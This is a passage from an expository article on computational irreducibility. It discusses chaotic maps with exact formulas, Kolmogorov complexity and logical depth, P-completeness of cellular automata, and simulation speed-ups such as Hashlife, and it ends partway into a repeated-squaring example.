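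Moore remarked that the best one can do is simulate the system, and identified this with Wolfram's computational irreducibility. His remark goes further than the proof, because the fate of the machine with the counter is also undecidable, yet its state after n steps is easy to find.

Moore's particle moves in three dimensions, but Miranda and Ramos (2025) proved in *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* that two are enough. For any Turing machine, there is a flat billiard table with fixed walls on which one bouncing particle carries out the computation. The walls have infinitely many small ripples but only finitely many points where they are not smooth.

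These machines need unlimited precision. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) notes that storing n tape cells in a position requires a precision of about 2^−n. For 100 cells on a table one metre wide, this is about 10^−30 metres, far smaller than a proton. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) reports that some researchers deny that undecidability has much practical importance, since every laboratory object is finite. Other physicists reply that infinite theories are a close and essential approximation of the real world. Climate scientists, for example, model the ocean as a continuous fluid because nobody can analyse it molecule by molecule. The objection that real objects are finite has less force against irreducibility, which concerns a finite number of steps and can matter in a finite system.

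### Chaos with a shortcut

A map is sensitive to initial conditions if there is some distance d such that every starting point has other starting points arbitrarily close to it whose paths are, at some later step, more than d away from its own. Definitions of chaos usually add further conditions, but sensitivity is the one that limits forecasts. A small error in measuring the starting state will eventually make the forecast badly wrong, however fast the computer is.

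The logistic map x → 4x(1 − x), for x between 0 and 1, is a standard example of chaos, but it has an exact solution. If the starting value is x = sin²θ, then 1 − x = cos²θ, and the next value is 4 sin²θ cos²θ = (2 sinθ cosθ)² = sin²(2θ). Each step doubles the angle, so the value after n steps is sin²(2ⁿθ). For x = 0.1, θ is about 0.32175 radians. After three steps the angle is 2.574, and its squared sine is 0.289, which agrees with the sequence 0.1, 0.36, 0.9216, 0.28901376.

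Doubling the angle also makes the map chaotic. Since sin² repeats every π, only the fractional part of 2ⁿθ/π matters. Each step moves the binary point of θ/π one place to the right, and the digit it passes no longer matters. Two starting values that agree in the first 40 binary digits of θ/π can therefore lead to completely different values after 40 steps.

The formula also saves computation. The exact decimals above have 1, 2, 4 and 8 digits, and the number of digits keeps doubling, so the exact value after 40 steps has more than a trillion. A forecaster who wants only the first few decimals after n steps can round along the way, but still needs on the order of n digits in the early steps. The n multiplications then take at least about n² digit operations in total. Fast methods can compute n digits of θ/π in a time that grows only slightly faster than n, and the formula then gives the answer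 without the intermediate values.

This shortcut fails if the map rounds every value to a fixed number of digits, as computer programs usually do. Here are some values from the exact map, rounded only for display, and from a map that rounds to two decimals at every step.

| Step | 0 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| Exact map | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
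| Rounded map | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.97 | 0.12 |

Each rounding shifts the angle slightly, and every later step doubles the shift. Correcting the formula would require knowing all the rounding errors, and the obvious way to find them is to run the map. With 16 decimals instead of two, the paths separate after roughly 50 steps. The exact map has a formula even though it is chaotic. The rounded map is not strictly chaotic, because it must end in a cycle (0.97, 0.12, 0.42 with two decimals), but no formula is known for the steps before the cycle.

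Rule 90 is a second chaotic system with a shortcut. For automata, two starting rows count as close if they agree on a long stretch around the middle cell. Suppose they differ in only one cell, k places from the middle. Because Rule 90 works by XOR, the difference between the two rows spreads exactly like the pattern from a single black cell, whose outer edges are always black. The difference therefore reaches the middle cell at step k, so the two middle cells eventually have different colours, however long the stretch on which the rows first agreed.

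Lucas's theorem still gives the colour of any cell directly. After a million steps, a cell is the XOR of 128 starting cells, one for each odd number in row 1,000,000 of Pascal's triangle. After 2^20 = 1,048,576 steps, it is the XOR of only two, the cells 1,048,576 places to its left and right.

### Chaos and computation

In *The Computational Capacity of the Logistic Family*, Rojas and Yampolsky (2026) found that among the maps x → ax(1 − x), with a between 0 and 4, undecidability occurs only in chaotic maps, but a typical chaotic map doesn't have it. They start each map at 0.5, record a 0 or a 1 at every step depending on whether the value is below 0.5, and ask whether a given string of 0s and 1s ever appears in the record. For almost every a (all except a set of total length zero), an algorithm that can look up the digits of a answers this in polynomial time. A substantial share of these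 maps are chaotic. For certain exceptional values of a, the question is as hard as the halting problem, and all of those maps are chaotic.

Very strong chaos can prevent a system from computing reliably. In *Computational Dynamical Systems*, Cotler and Rezchikov (2024) prove that no Axiom A system, a class that includes the most uniformly chaotic systems, can robustly simulate a universal Turing machine. They call a simulation robust if, for every tape, all points in a small region around the tape's code lead to the same computation. Axiom A systems have only finitely many basic sets, the pieces on which long-term motion settles.

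The proof uses the fact that a universal machine can imitate a machine that has any number of states and always stays in its starting state. A robust simulation would need a separate region for each state, and the map would have to keep points in their region. Each region must then contain at least one basic set, so the simulation is impossible if there are more states than basic sets.

Cotler and Rezchikov construct a smooth map of a disc that simulates a universal machine robustly, although the permitted error can become arbitrarily small for some tapes. Small enough errors in the starting point don't change the result of a computation, so sensitivity to such errors doesn't explain why the result is hard to predict.

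Some researchers have suggested that computation occurs only at the "edge of chaos", between very orderly and fully chaotic behaviour. Delvenne, Kůrka and Blondel refuted this in *Decidability and Universality in Symbolic Dynamical Systems* by constructing a system that is both chaotic and universal. They left open whether a cellular automaton could be both. *Trace Complexity of Chaotic Reversible Cellular Automata* (2014) presents a cellular automaton that is both chaotic and universal.

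### Random-looking rows with short descriptions

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The choice of programming language affects this length by at most a constant, because a program in one language can include a translator for another.

Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. There are 2^m strings of m bits, but fewer than 2^(m−10) programs shorter than m − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,000 can be shortened by more than 10 bits. A long record of coin tosses will almost certainly be close to incompressible.

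The rows that Rule 30 produces from one black cell look random but have low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can generate them. If r is a row read as a binary number, the next row is r XOR (2r OR 4r). Starting from 1, this gives 7, which is 111 in binary, and then 25, which is 11001. A program for row n needs only this rule, the starting value and the number n, so its length is at most about log₂ n bits plus a constant. Row 1,000,000 has 2,000,001 cells, yet a program of fewer than 100 characters produces it. The same bound holds for every elementary automaton started from one cell, so high Kolmogorov complexity cannot explain why Rule 30 is hard to predict. Rows can also have high complexity and be easy to predict, as happens when coin tosses set the starting row of Rule 170. That rule only shifts the row, so row n can be found by shifting the starting row n places.

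No algorithm can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, a short program could search through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. But that program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the string's complexity could not exceed a million bits, which is a contradiction.

Wolfram (1985), in *Origins of Randomness in Physical Systems*, used "random" in a more practical sense. Physicists usually attributed apparent randomness to noise from outside a system. Wolfram argued that many nonlinear systems behave in ways so complicated that they would seem random in all practical experiments even without that noise, and suggested that fluid turbulence arises this way. In this sense, whether something seems random depends on how much computing an observer can do.

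Cryptographers make this dependence exact by defining pseudorandomness. A pseudorandom generator turns a secret string of k random bits, called the seed, into a longer string. An algorithm can try to distinguish this output from coin tosses by accepting some strings and rejecting others. For every algorithm that runs in time polynomial in k, its chances of accepting the output and of accepting coin tosses must differ by an amount that shrinks faster than 1/k^c, for every constant c. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that this is equivalent to requiring that no such algorithm can guess the next bit from the earlier ones noticeably more than half the time.

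An algorithm with unlimited time can easily recognise the output of a pseudorandom generator. Suppose the generator turns a k-bit seed into a string of 2k bits. The algorithm can try all 2^k seeds and check whether any of them produces the string. Since there are 2^(2k) strings of that length, coin tosses would match an output with a probability of at most 1/2^k. The same string can therefore pass as random when tested by a fast algorithm but be clearly non-random when tested by a slow one, although its Kolmogorov complexity is the same in both cases.

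Pseudorandomness and irreducibility both concern computing time, but someone trying to predict a pseudorandom generator doesn't know the seed, whereas irreducibility concerns a predictor who knows the rule and the entire starting state. For example, ciphers are commonly used to produce a long string by encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a secret key and joining the resulting blocks. If the cipher is secure, the string is pseudorandom to anyone without the key. It isn't irreducible, however, because someone with the key can find the millionth block by encrypting 1,000,000, without computing the 999,999 blocks before it.

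An irreducible process does not have to be pseudorandom. If such a process printed every result twice, an observer could predict every second entry by copying the one before it, but finding the millionth entry would still require about as much computation as running the process to that point.

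## How it relates to logical depth

Kolmogorov complexity measures a program's length but not its running time. In the 1970s the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure that accounts for both, which he called logical depth. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, quote his example of an ephemeris, a table of the positions of the moon and planets on every day for a hundred years. The table contains no more information than the equations and starting positions used to compute it, but it saves its owner the work of calculating, which is what Bennett wanted to measure.

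A string is deep if all its short programs are slow. A record of coin tosses is shallow because no program for it is much shorter than one that simply prints it. A million zeros are shallow too, because a short loop prints them quickly. Depth is a property of one finished string, while irreducibility is a property of a process over every n. An irreducible process can have shallow states at every step, even though those states take a lot of computation to find.

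### The significance level

Bennett first considered defining depth as the running time of a string's shortest program. Suppose a string's shortest program has 1,000 bits and runs for a trillion steps, while a program of 1,005 bits prints the string directly. The string would count as extremely deep because of a five-bit difference. In *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?*, Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin (2023) quote Bennett's objection that a slight change to the string could make the other program the shortest and change the depth enormously. Switching to another universal machine could have the same effect.

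Bennett therefore also allowed programs that are slightly longer than the shortest. If K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x and |p| is the length of a program p, the depth of x at significance level s is

D_s(x) = min { running time of p : p outputs x and |p| ≤ K(x) + s }.

The string in the example is deep at level 4 but shallow at level 5. For a string to be deep at level 20, every fast program for it must be more than 20 bits longer than the shortest program. If coin tosses determined a program's bits, each fast program would be over a million times less likely to come up than the shortest one. In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett compares the level to the confidence level of a statistical test. Any string can arise in many ways, so the string alone can never prove that it came from a long computation, but it can make a short one very unlikely.

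Bennett refined the definition again because many fast programs can have a substantial combined probability even if each is unlikely. For example, 1,024 programs that are each 10 bits longer than the shortest have the same total probability as the shortest. As Vereshchagin and Shen explain, he settled on the running time of the fastest program that is compressible by fewer than s bits. The simpler definition is enough to compare depth with irreducibility.

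Antunes, Souto and Vitányi proved in *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (2013) that raising the significance level by one bit can reduce a string's depth by an amount that no computable function of the string's length can bound. A claim that a string is deep is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the level.

Deep strings exist. A simplified version of Bennett's proof uses a program that simulates every program shorter than N/2 bits for 2^N steps, then prints the first N-bit string that none of them produced. Such a string must exist because there are fewer than 2^(N/2) of these programs but 2^N strings. The searching program is short, since it needs only a fixed set of instructions and the number N. Every program that produces the string within 2^N steps has at least N/2 bits, so the string is deep even at a level close to N/2.

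Natural examples are harder to find. Bennett suggested the second million digits of π, which look random but can be produced by a short program that computes two million digits and discards the first half. Nobody has proved that these digits are deep, and they cannot be very deep, because fast methods can compute n digits in time that grows only slightly faster than n.

### Defining irreducibility by depth

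Zwirn and Delahaye considered two definitions based on depth before they settled on one that compares the paths of computations. They used the simplest version of depth, the running time of the shortest program.

Under one definition, an automaton is irreducible if every row is deeper than the row before it. This definition was rejected because an irreducible automaton might occasionally produce a shallow row. The other definition requires only that row n have depth at least cn² for infinitely many n, where c is a positive constant. The n² was chosen to match the amount of computation needed to simulate a growing pattern.

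This second condition is too easy to satisfy, because the number n can itself be deep. For example, suppose an automaton starts with one black cell and adds a black cell at each end of the row at every step. Row n then has 2n + 1 black cells. Adding a few instructions for counting cells turns any program that prints row n into one that prints n, so the row is about as deep as the number. For every large enough N, Bennett's construction, with a limit of 5^N steps instead of 2^N, gives a number n with N binary digits and a depth greater than n². The automaton therefore meets the condition, although anyone can write down any of its rows directly.

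Zwirn and Delahaye themselves object that defining irreducibility by logical depth would exclude a process whose only states are 0 and 1. The outputs of such a process are all shallow, however hard they are to predict.

Zwirn later gave an example that may be irreducible. For each k from 1 to n, take the kth binary digit of 3^k, counting from the right. Let f(n) be 1 if the sum of these digits is odd and 0 if it is even. The first five powers are 11, 1001, 11011, 1010001 and 11110011 in binary, which give the digits 1, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so f(5) is 0. Zwirn thinks a machine has to compute all the earlier values of f to find f(n). It could avoid computing them by adding the digits in reverse order, but it would still have n digits to add.

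### One program or many

A shortcut has to be one program that works for every n. The states are shallow as long as each has a nearly shortest program that prints it quickly, and this program can differ for each n. "Print 0" and "print 1" together cover every value of the one-bit function, but neither is a shortcut.

Zwirn and Delahaye draw the same distinction. They conclude that irreducibility lies in how successive states are related, not in any single state.

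### From depth to irreducibility

Depth rules out shortcuts if it persists for typical values of n. Suppose a fixed program q, given any n, prints the first n bits of some sequence in t(n) steps. Adding the binary digits of n to q gives a program that prints those n bits without any input. If n has k binary digits, the length of this program is k bits plus the length of q and a small constant.

For most n, no program for the first n bits is much shorter than the one built from q. Counting the bits gives n, so if n has k binary digits, a much shorter program for the bits would also give a program for n much shorter than k bits. Fewer than one in 1,000 of the numbers with k binary digits have a program shorter than k − 11 bits. For all the others, the program built from q is longer than the shortest program for the bits by at most the length of q plus a constant. With that difference as the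 significance level, the depth of the first n bits is at most about t(n).

So if, at every fixed level, the first n bits have a depth greater than T(n) for typical n, no fixed program can print them in much less than T(n) steps. The condition has to hold at every level because q might be large. It has to hold for typical n because n itself can be deep for reasons unrelated to the sequence, as with the row of black cells.

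The conclusion is weaker for a single bit. A method that finds the nth bit in t(n) steps can print the first n bits in about n·t(n) steps. If the first n bits have a depth of order n², no method can always find the nth bit in far fewer than n steps, but one that takes n^1.5 steps remains possible. For one column of a cellular automaton, that would be much faster than simulation, which takes about n² steps to reach the nth bit.

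Depth is also hard to prove. Bennett points out that proving a lower bound on depth requires showing that no equally simple cause could have produced the same result more quickly. This is at least as hard as ruling out a fast program that works for every n, because the proof must also rule out programs that work for only one n.

### From irreducibility to depth

The converse fails, as the one-bit function shows, and it can also fail for long states. Suppose that coin tosses set the starting row of Rule 30 and that Rule 30 has no shortcut from such rows.

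A block of N cells in the next row depends on N + 2 cells in the starting row. The two rightmost of these can have any colours. Since each new cell is left XOR (centre OR right), those two colours and the last new cell determine the old cell to their left. The new cell before it then determines the next old cell, and so on to the left end. Every block of N cells therefore has exactly four possible predecessors, one for each colouring of those two cells. So if all starting blocks are equally likely, all blocks in the next row are too, and the same argument applies at every later step.

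After a million steps, a block of 1,000 cells is still equivalent to 1,000 coin tosses. It is nearly always close to incompressible, so no program for it is much shorter than one that just prints it. The block is therefore shallow, although calculating it from the starting row could take a million steps of simulation.

The long computation may still show up in the relation between the two rows. Bennett describes a similar case in which x is a deep string, r is a random string of the same length, and y is r XOR x. Both r and y are almost certainly incompressible and therefore shallow, but r XOR y gives back x immediately, so the two strings together are deep. Similarly, the starting row and the later block could be deep as a pair. Zwirn and Delahaye mention a version of depth that measures the time needed to compute one string from another. It would suit this case better, but it still applies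 to each pair of strings separately.

### A survey of small machines

Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, looked for shortcuts by experiment. They ran all 2,985,984 Turing machines with three states and two symbols on a tape that ends on the right, giving each machine the numbers 0 to 20 as inputs. A machine halted if its head ran off the end of the tape, and they stopped any run that lasted more than 1,000 steps. They read the final tape as a binary number.

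Some machines had halted for only some of the 21 inputs. Zenil and colleagues gave the known results to a Mathematica function that looks for a formula behind a sequence of whole numbers, and used the formula to fill in the missing results. They did this for each machine's outputs, running times and tape use, then ran the machines for longer to check the filled-in results.

They tested 1,684 machines this way, counting those that carry out the same computation as one. In the first round, 45 predictions were wrong, and in another 108 cases the longer runs produced values the software had not predicted. They then made the software focus on the later values of each sequence and ran the machines for up to two million steps. Only eight machines, or 0.47%, still had no formula. The slowest of them took 894,481,409 steps to halt.

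Zenil and colleagues also drew a random sample of 56 million four-state machines and kept those whose early outputs matched a function already found in smaller machines. They gave 30,955 of these to the software, which failed on 69. This low failure rate is weak evidence about four-state machines in general, because the selection favoured familiar functions.

A correct prediction in this survey is weak evidence of a shortcut, because a formula that fits 21 values may fail at the 22nd. The three-state machines computed 3,886 different functions on these inputs, and the first eight values were enough to tell them all apart. A stored table could therefore have supplied the other 13 values without a formula. To establish a shortcut for every n, someone would have to derive the formula from the machine's rules and show that using it takes less computation than running the machine.

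The failures are even weaker evidence of irreducibility. The software was given only the numbers, whereas irreducibility concerns a predictor who also knows the rules. It was also only one of infinitely many possible predictors. For one four-state machine, it predicted a running time of 45,925 steps instead of the correct 43,739. Yet taking every second running time in that sequence from 19 onwards gives 19, 59, 179, 539 and so on, and the correct answer follows from the fact that each of these is three times the one before it plus 2.

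One of the eight remaining machines has outputs that follow a simple pattern, although the software could find no formula for them. They begin 21, 43, 1367, 2735, 1398111. In binary, the first four are 10101, 101011, 10101010111 and 101010101111. The mth output is the digits 10 repeated 2^⌈m/2⌉ times, where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up, followed by m ones. This formula fits all 11 outputs that Zenil and colleagues list, the last of which has 42 decimal digits.

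## What has been proved about the absence of shortcuts

Proving that a process has no shortcut requires ruling out every possible program, including those nobody has thought of, so failing to find a formula is not enough. A proof that there is no shortcut has to establish a lower bound, which is a minimum number of steps that every method needs. Computer scientists have proved some lower bounds outright, but many others depend on unproved assumptions.

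### A process with no large shortcut

One can build a process that no program can predict much faster than by running it. Let C be a machine that starts with a blank tape and works in stages, with stage m lasting exactly 4^m steps. One cell of the tape, the output cell, holds a 0 or a 1, and the task is to find which digit it holds at step t. In stage m, which ends at step t_m, C takes a program from a list on which every program appears infinitely often and runs it on the input t_m. If the program outputs a prediction before the stage ends, C writes the opposite digit in the output cell. If the program takes too long, C writes 0.

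Suppose a program p predicts the output cell correctly at every step. Then p can never finish during one of its own stages, because C would make its prediction wrong. C takes on the order of m steps to carry out each step of p, since emulating 4^m steps of another machine costs a factor proportional to the logarithm of 4^m. So p needs at least about 4^m/m steps. The stages lengthen so quickly that t_m is only about a third larger than 4^m. At infinitely many steps t, p therefore takes at least t/log t steps, up to a constant factor that depends on p, while running C takes t steps. No program that is always right can beat simulation by much more than a factor of log t. (Zwirn's definition of irreducibility also restricts the route a program may take, and this argument says nothing about routes.)

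This proof uses diagonalisation, the method that shows the halting problem is undecidable, with a time limit added. The same method gives the time hierarchy theorem, which Zwirn and Delahaye state for two-tape machines. If f(n) is an ordinary time bound larger than n, and g(n) grows faster than log n, then some yes-or-no problem can be solved in at most f(n)g(n) steps, but no machine can solve it in O(f(n)) steps. For example, some problems can be solved in n² log² n steps but not in n².

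The theorem explains why nobody can speed up a universal machine by much more than log² n. Suppose a problem can be solved in n²(log n)^1.1 steps but not in n². A universal machine can solve it by emulation in n²(log n)^2.1 steps. If another machine did everything the universal machine does, but faster by a factor of (log n)^2.1, it would solve the problem in n² steps, which is impossible. The exponent 1.1 can be as close to 1 as we like, so the limit is about log² n. (Zwirn and Delahaye start from a problem that takes n² log² n steps, which by the same arithmetic gives a weaker limit of log³ n.) The limit applies only to a method that has to work for every program.

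No lower bound can show that simulation is optimal to the exact step. A machine with a larger alphabet can store ten cells in one symbol and do the work of several steps at once. The linear speed-up theorem uses this method to reduce running time by any constant factor.

In 1967 Manuel Blum constructed problems that have no fastest program and allow far larger savings. For one of them, given any program with running time T(n), another program takes at most log T(n) steps for all large n, and that program can be improved in the same way. Computing the rows of an elementary automaton cannot be like this, because simulation reaches row n in about n² steps and a few such improvements would leave less than one step. But Rule 30 might show a milder version, with methods that take n^1.5 steps, n^1.25, n^1.125 and so on, none of them the fastest.

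### Problems that resist parallel computers

The best-known lower bounds for particular automata concern parallel time. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that one processor can solve in time polynomial in the input length n. NC contains those that a parallel computer with a polynomial number of processors can solve in at most some fixed power of log n rounds. For example, parallel processors can add a million numbers in 20 rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on.

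A problem in P is P-complete if a program with very little memory, proportional to log n, can convert every other problem in P into it. These conversions are easy to parallelise, so if any P-complete problem were in NC, all of P would be. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NC, and therefore that P-complete problems are inherently sequential.

The standard P-complete problem is to find the output of a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates from its inputs. Any computation of t steps can be written as a circuit with a number of levels proportional to t. Each level affects the next in arbitrary ways, and it is hard to see how anyone could find the output without going through the levels in order.

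Moore (1997), in *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness*, showed how to build such circuits inside a very simple automaton on a three-dimensional grid. Each cell has six neighbours and takes whichever state, occupied or empty, is held by at least four of the seven cells in its neighbourhood, including itself.

A wire in this automaton is a long channel with a U-shaped cross-section. Its walls never change, because each occupied cell has at least four occupied cells in its neighbourhood. The empty cells along the trough have three, one short of a majority. If one of them becomes occupied, the next has four and becomes occupied a step later, so a signal travels along the wire.

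Three wires meet at a single empty cell to form a gate. If two of that cell's other neighbours are permanently occupied, it needs signals from two wires, which makes an AND gate. If three are permanently occupied, a signal from one wire is enough, which makes an OR gate. Signals never switch off, so they don't have to arrive together. The automaton needs no NOT gates, because every negation can be moved back to the circuit's inputs by repeatedly replacing NOT (a AND b) with (NOT a) OR (NOT b), and NOT (a OR b) with (NOT a) AND (NOT b).

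Moore showed how to convert any circuit into a starting pattern from which a particular cell eventually becomes occupied if and only if the circuit's output is true. Predicting this automaton is therefore P-complete. Every cell in the construction changes at most once, so even simple-looking behaviour can be hard to predict.

The difficulty of prediction can depend on the number of dimensions. The majority rule is easy to predict in one dimension, because any block of two or more equal cells is stable and alternating stretches shrink from their ends. Moore left the two-dimensional case open, since fast parallel methods exist for AND-OR circuits whose wires don't cross. *Complexity of Fungal Automaton Prediction* (2026) gives another example with "freezing" automata, whose cells can change state in only one direction. Prediction is in NC for every one-dimensional freezing automaton, but P-complete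 for a two-dimensional automaton that applies one such rule along the rows and columns of a grid.

Rule 110 has only one dimension, but its cells can change back and forth. Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, used a faster emulation of Turing machines to prove that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. Woods and Neary (2009) explain that the earlier emulation used a tag system that stored the machine's tape in unary. A number stored in unary takes up as many symbols as its value, so 40 binary cells could require about a trillion symbols. According to Neary (2008), the improvement came from showing that cyclic tag systems, which Rule 110's gliders simulate, can emulate Turing machines in polynomial time. Without this result, a short computation could become an exponentially long Rule 110 pattern, and the conversion would not establish P-completeness.

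### What P-completeness leaves open

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) infers from the universality of Rule 110 that finding a cell in row N "requires simulating each step in sequence, without shortcuts". *Nontrivial Turmites are Turing-universal* (2017) similarly describes P-completeness as meaning that the naive method is optimal. Both claims go further than the theorems. Universality alone doesn't even imply P-completeness. *The Mirage of Universality in Cellular Automata* (2021) presents automata that can carry out any computation, but so inefficiently that, under another standard assumption about complexity classes, predicting them isn't P-complete.

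P-completeness also permits large parallel speed-ups. A method that predicted t steps in √t rounds would predict a million steps in 1,000 rounds. It would not put the problem in NC, because √t grows faster than any power of log t. Moore points out that such power-law speed-ups might exist even if P ≠ NC, and cites one for a model of branching growth. He conjectures that majority voting has none. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* uses a stricter form of P-completeness to limit the possible speed-up for lattice gases, which are idealised fluids made of particles that hop between grid points and collide. No parallel method can predict these gases in fewer than about √t rounds, unless parallel computers can give a power-law speed-up for every problem in P.

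P-completeness does not rule out a shortcut that reduces total work. Circuit evaluation is P-complete, yet a single processor can do it by visiting each gate once, so the work is only proportional to the circuit's size. An algorithm that predicted row n of Rule 110 in n^1.1 operations instead of n² would likewise be consistent with P-completeness, provided that the operations had to happen largely one after another.

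The conversion of Turing machines into Rule 110 patterns implies, without any unproved assumption, that no method can predict Rule 110 from every starting row in time polynomial in the length of the row's description and the number of digits in t. Lucas's theorem provides such a method for Rule 90, by comparing digits. Suppose one existed for Rule 110. A program that takes 2^n steps on inputs of length n becomes a Rule 110 pattern with at most about 2^(kn) rows, for some constant k, and that number has only about kn binary digits. The method would then find the program's result in polynomial time, which the time hierarchy theorem rules out for some programs. The argument does not exclude a method whose running time grows like a small power of t, such as t^(1/k).

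### Automata that do parallelise

Many automata, including some that look complicated, can be predicted faster than by simulating them. Moore (2018), in *Quasi-Linear Cellular Automata*, considers automata in which each new cell combines the two cells diagonally above it. Finding one cell after t steps by simulation requires filling in a triangle below t + 1 starting cells, which takes t(t + 1)/2 operations or t parallel rounds. If the rule adds the two cells modulo a fixed number, binomial coefficients give the answer, as they do for Rule 90. This method takes work proportional to t, the least possible for a method that reads all the starting cells, and about log t parallel rounds.

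Moore shows that an algebraic structure weaker than linearity is often enough for efficient prediction. He calls an automaton quasi-linear if it isn't linear in the ordinary sense but can still be predicted efficiently. Predicting t steps of his examples takes total work of order t log t, t log² t or t^α with α below 2, and at most about log² t parallel rounds. For a million steps, log² t is about 400.

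*Predicting Non-linear Cellular Automata Quickly by Decomposing Them into Linear Ones* (Moore and Pnin, 2018) extends this to a wide range of non-linear automata. One of its results concerns Rule 18, which makes a white cell black if exactly one of its neighbours was black, and turns every black cell white. Wherever every second cell is white, Rule 18 acts exactly like Rule 90. A random starting row develops some regions where the even positions are white and others where the odd positions are white. The boundaries between these regions, called defects, move as if at random and vanish in pairs when they meet. Moore and Pnin can predict the motion of these defects in about log² t rounds.

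### The unproved assumption

Nobody has proved that P ≠ NC. Two results from late 2026 bear on how far to trust assumptions of this kind.

3-SAT is the problem of finding true or false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the exponential time hypothesis, which stated that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps. Researchers derived many other lower bounds from it, but in October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the hypothesis is false. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives the new algorithm's running time. Its exponent is of order n log log n/√(log n), which grows more slowly than n.

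The disproof has no direct bearing on P ≠ NC, but much of the support for both assumptions came from failed attempts to refute them. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, includes a two-year-old draft about the similar belief that no method can find three numbers in a list of n numbers that add up to zero in much less than n² steps. The first reason the draft gives is that many people had tried to find such a method. The draft itself says that this is not mathematical evidence, and the blog published it as an example of a dated view. Wolfram's case for the irreducibility of Rule 30 also relies partly on failed attempts to find a shortcut.

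In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, a lower bound that computer scientists had sought since the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent of a matrix. For an n × n matrix, the permanent and the determinant are both sums of the same n! products of entries, except that the determinant subtracts half of them. For a 20 × 20 matrix, each sum has about 2.4 × 10^18 terms. The determinant nevertheless has a shortcut, Gaussian elimination, which takes about n³ operations. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic proved, partly by diagonalisation, that a circuit that computes the permanent by addition and multiplication needs at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations for some constant c > 0, which grows faster than any polynomial in n.

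Mathematicians already cared about the permanent, whereas machine C exists only to make a theorem true. But the lower bound covers only circuits that add and multiply, and ordinary programs may be more powerful. Fortnow concludes that the proof supplies no technique for separating traditional complexity classes such as P and NC. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the failure of the exponential time hypothesis lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that the proof of VP ≠ VNP then raised it to 96%.

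Any polynomial-size circuit that adds and multiplies can be parallelised to a depth of order log² n, provided the degree of the polynomials it computes grows only polynomially. This shows that a computation can seem inherently sequential and still have a parallel shortcut. The theorem doesn't help with Rule 30, which computes each new cell as left + centre + right + centre × right, modulo 2, because the multiplication can double the degree at every row.

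### Speed-ups that work for any rule

In 1984 Bill Gosper published a method of simulating the Game of Life, now called Hashlife, that avoids computing the same block of cells twice. Influence in Life spreads by at most one cell per generation. A square block with sides of 8 cells therefore determines the 4 × 4 square at its centre two generations later, and a block with sides of 2^k cells determines the central square with sides half as long 2^(k−2) generations later. Hashlife stores each block's result in a table. To find the result for a new block, it first looks up or computes the results for nine overlapping blocks of half the size. It then assembles these into four more blocks of that size and finds their results.

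If a pattern is regular, most of those blocks are already in the table. For a single glider on an empty grid, doubling the number of generations adds only a few new blocks, so simulating a trillion generations takes about 40 small additions to the table. If no block ever repeated, Hashlife would be slower than ordinary simulation. When both the side of the block and the number of generations double, ordinary simulation does 8 times as much work, because it updates four times the area for twice as long, while Hashlife would have to compute 13 blocks of the original size. Natal and Al-saadi (2025) note in *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition* that Hashlife performs poorly in practice on chaotic patterns.

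Natal and Al-saadi describe a method for one-dimensional automata that doesn't depend on repetition. They combine k steps of a rule into one larger rule, stored as a table, and compute only every kth row. This reduces the work of reaching row n from about n² to n²/k. For an elementary automaton, the table has 2^(2k+1) entries and takes on the order of k²·2^(2k) steps to build. The best k grows in proportion to log n and makes building the table take about as long as computing the rows. For a million rows, it is about 14, which requires a table of 537 million entries. The total time is O(n²/log n), and the table takes O(n²/(log n)³) space.

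Because k grows with n, this method saves more than a constant factor and so meets the literal definition of a shortcut. By that definition, every one-dimensional automaton, including Rule 30, would be reducible. A claim that Rule 30 is irreducible is therefore interesting only if it allows logarithmic savings but rules out larger ones, such as a reduction from n² to n^1.9.

Even the logarithmic saving depends on what counts as a step. Natal and Al-saadi count each table look-up as one step, as is usual in the analysis of algorithms, although the address of an entry has about 2k binary digits. If reading each digit counts as a step, the gain in total work disappears. They note that their method reduces circuit depth but increases circuit size.

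On real computers, the ordinary method is several times faster for any reasonable number of rows, because processors can update many cells at once and read memory in sequence. Natal and Al-saadi estimate that a table covering 27 steps at a time would fill 4.5 petabytes and would overtake the ordinary method after running for about 60 years.

### A shortcut for those who know one fact

Repeated squaring looks irreducible to almost everyone but has a simple shortcut. It starts with a number x, squares it, keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number N, and repeats. Here are the first ten squarings for N = 77 and x = 2.

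| Squarings | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| Remainder | 2 | 4 | 16 | 25 | 9 | 4 | 16 | 25 | 9 | 4 | 16 |

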